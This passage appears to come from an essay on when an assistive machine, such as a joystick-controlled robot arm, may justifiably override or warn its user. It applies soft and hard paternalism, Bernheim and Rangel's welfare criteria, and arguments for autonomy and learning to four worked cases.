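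The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a general principle, called soft paternalism. As Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg would let the law protect people from their own choices only when those choices are not voluntary enough. A choice is less voluntary if someone makes it under threat, in an unsuitable emotional state, or because of a factual mistake or faulty reasoning. The larger and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Hard paternalists would sometimes protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices. Feinberg was writing about criminal law and accepted milder measures, such as a tax to discourage smoking, so his limits may be too strict for a robot arm that only slows someone down.

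Suppose the man at the bridge speaks only Japanese and can't understand the warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, but would let him go if he knows, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist might keep holding him. Soft paternalism therefore allows delays as well as warnings. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes an earlier formula of Feinberg's that explicitly permits temporary intervention to establish whether someone is acting voluntarily.

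Another distinction is between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends. One person jumps out of a window expecting to float to the ground, and another jumps because they think it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist would restrain only the first, while a strong paternalist might restrain both. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) similarly asks whether the person is wrong by a standard within their own point of view or by an outside one. A machine that infers someone's goal and corrects their actions to serve it is meant to be a weak paternalist. But if it infers the wrong goal, it acts like a strong paternalist by mistake, imposing an end the person doesn't have.

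### Whether a consistent preference lies beneath the errors

Economists dispute the first step of the argument, that the person has a goal. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for people without asking what they truly want. Roughly, they count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, they accept that there is no clear answer.

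Bernheim and Rangel reduce the number of conflicts among a person's choices by discarding those in which the person misperceived the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They choose differently when they are paying attention, so we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that involves such a misperception and conflicts with the person's other choices. A machine could apply this definition without a full theory of rationality, for example by checking whether someone had looked at a label.

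Infante and colleagues doubt that removing people's errors would always leave a consistent preference. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this information may not settle how much health and enjoyment should count. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without any error in his reasoning. A machine designed to correct Joe's choice would then have no right answer to replace it with.

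They also describe an experiment in which students typically valued a coffee mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, but at $7.12 when they had already received it and could sell it back. The two values are hard to reconcile, but we can't tell from this which one is wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are complicated. Those options can be ranked by price alone, regardless of anyone's opinion of them.

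The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on the display, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't rank the two unless there is a reason to discard one of his choices. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) defends the search for underlying preferences by basing it on how well a person's attitudes fit together, which doesn't require a perfectly rational reasoner inside them. That may answer the psychological objection, but Joe could make his attitudes fit together by settling on either cake or fruit, and a machine would still have to guess which.

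### Four uses of a joystick

Four people are steering a robot arm, and the machine scores each one's movement as suboptimal:

- One wants the cup on the left, but a tremor jerks their hand to the right.
- One steers towards a pill bottle, wrongly believing that it holds the right medicine.
- One steers towards a slice of cake that they will regret eating.
- One takes a slow, curving route to the cup because they enjoy steering.

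None of these writers discusses robot arms, but their principles suggest the following:

| Case | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism | Bernheim and Rangel | Infante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor | Override | Override | Override, to carry out the person's choice | Override, since a jerk isn't a choice |
| Wrong medicine | Delay and inform, then respect the decision | Delay and inform, then override if the harm is severe | Inform, and follow the informed choice | Inform, since the mistake is uncontroversial |
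| Cake | Inform at most | Override only if the harm is great | No clear answer | Respect the choice |
| Slow route | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The tremor is the easiest case, because correcting it carries out the person's choice. Bernheim and Rangel mention that impairments can prevent people from acting on their decisions, as well as from understanding their options. A warning would be useless, since the person already knows about the tremor, and a delay would only slow the arm. The machine could still mistake a quick deliberate movement for a tremor, so the person should be able to turn the correction off.

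Mill discussed a case similar to that of the medicine. He thought the law could require warning labels on poisons, because no buyer could wish not to know what they had bought. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons expensive or impossible to get for legitimate uses. A robot arm can similarly stop and tell the person what it has read on the bottle.

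The person's response to the warning is also evidence. Suppose the machine is 90% sure that the bottle is wrong. After a warning, someone with the right bottle carries on 90% of the time, perhaps because they refilled it themselves, while someone with the wrong one carries on only 5% of the time. If the person carries on, the probability that the bottle is wrong falls to 33%.

Whether the machine should then let go depends on the stakes. Suppose withholding the right medicine loses 2 points and taking the wrong one loses 3. A machine that maximises expected value would let go, because letting go loses 1 point on average and blocking loses 1.33. If the wrong medicine loses 10 points, the machine would keep blocking, because letting go loses 3.33. Feinberg's standard would also allow a longer delay when the harm is greater, for example until the person has read the label aloud. But once they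 have shown that they understand, a soft paternalist has no further reason to hold their arm.

The cake case is harder because the person isn't wrong about any facts. On Feinberg's view, future regret doesn't justify interference. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist can't justify stopping them for the sake of their older selves.

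Bernheim and Rangel find no way to decide which choice to follow when a person would refuse cake in the morning but wants it later. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet distorted it, while others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Asking the person in advance which choice to follow doesn't help, because they would again be choosing without the cake in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel treat addiction differently, citing evidence that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. A machine that followed their reasoning might give weight to a smoker's earlier decision to quit, but have no way to decide whether to stop someone from eating cake.

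An override would be easier to defend if the person had asked for it. Feinberg's idea of autonomy includes the power to make commitments that bind you later, so a machine could keep the cake out of reach at the person's request. But Mill argued that nobody should enforce a contract to sell yourself into slavery, because it gives up all your future freedom. By the same reasoning, a lock that opens tomorrow is easier to justify than one the person can never remove.

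The slow route is a mistake only if the reward function counts time and leaves out enjoyment. A few lost seconds hardly justify taking over, even if a strong paternalist might call the enjoyment irrational, as some would call riding a motorcycle without a helmet to feel the wind. If the route carried boiling water over another person's lap, the machine could intervene to protect that person, and this wouldn't be paternalism.

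### Reasons to let people make mistakes

Even a correct override can leave someone worse off if making their own decisions is part of what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a serious possibility. If the right object is worth 1 point more than the wrong one, but losing the decision takes away 2, the override leaves the person 1 point worse off. A reward function that scores only where the arm ends up would leave out this loss. Lunar Lander players felt more in control when help was selective, which suggests that people mind some kinds of interference much more than others.

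People also learn from their mistakes. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, writes that people whom the law forces to behave morally can hardly develop critical judgement. Similarly, a beginner may not learn to steer if the machine always corrects the steering, although practice won't cure a tremor. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) extends the concern to larger choices, arguing that when people are still working out what future they want, we should also judge an assistant by how it affects their ability to understand and revise their plans.

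A third reason is accountability. Mill writes in *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, an earlier chapter of *On Liberty*, that people should be free "to do the action and stand the consequences". If a machine secretly replaces someone's push and the arm then knocks over a glass, that person may get the blame for a movement they didn't make.

Hidden help raises a similar problem even when it only nudges. Suppose the joystick pulls gently towards the fruit. By one test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pull limits the person's autonomy if they would reject it once they knew about it and it would then stop working. Telling people about the help doesn't have to make it less effective. The encyclopedia cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew why it was there.

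### When the harm is severe or permanent

These reasons carry less weight when a mistake could kill or permanently injure someone. Arneson points out that paternalistic rules range from making drivers wear seat belts to making everyone live by a particular religion, so a right against interference is implausible if it is equally strong in every case. Arneson calls absolute opposition to interference "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the harm enormous. The argument from learning also fails if the mistake is fatal. When the danger is less extreme, a beginner can often practise safely, with cold water in the cup instead of boiling.

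Even a severe harm doesn't justify an override if a milder intervention would prevent it. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, sets seven conditions for it, including strong evidence, a significant harm and the lack of a less restrictive alternative. An override by a robot arm will often fail that last condition, because the arm can usually stop and warn the person first. A car on a railway crossing can't safely stop, and if a train is coming there may be no time to explain, so overriding a driver who brakes there is much easier to justify.

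Hard paternalism also requires someone to decide which harms are bad enough to justify overriding a person. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define what it means for a person to flourish, and leaves the question open. Designers of a machine that only warns people can also leave it open, because people can reject the machine's judgement. If the machine keeps hold of the arm after the person has understood the warning, its designers have decided the question for that person.
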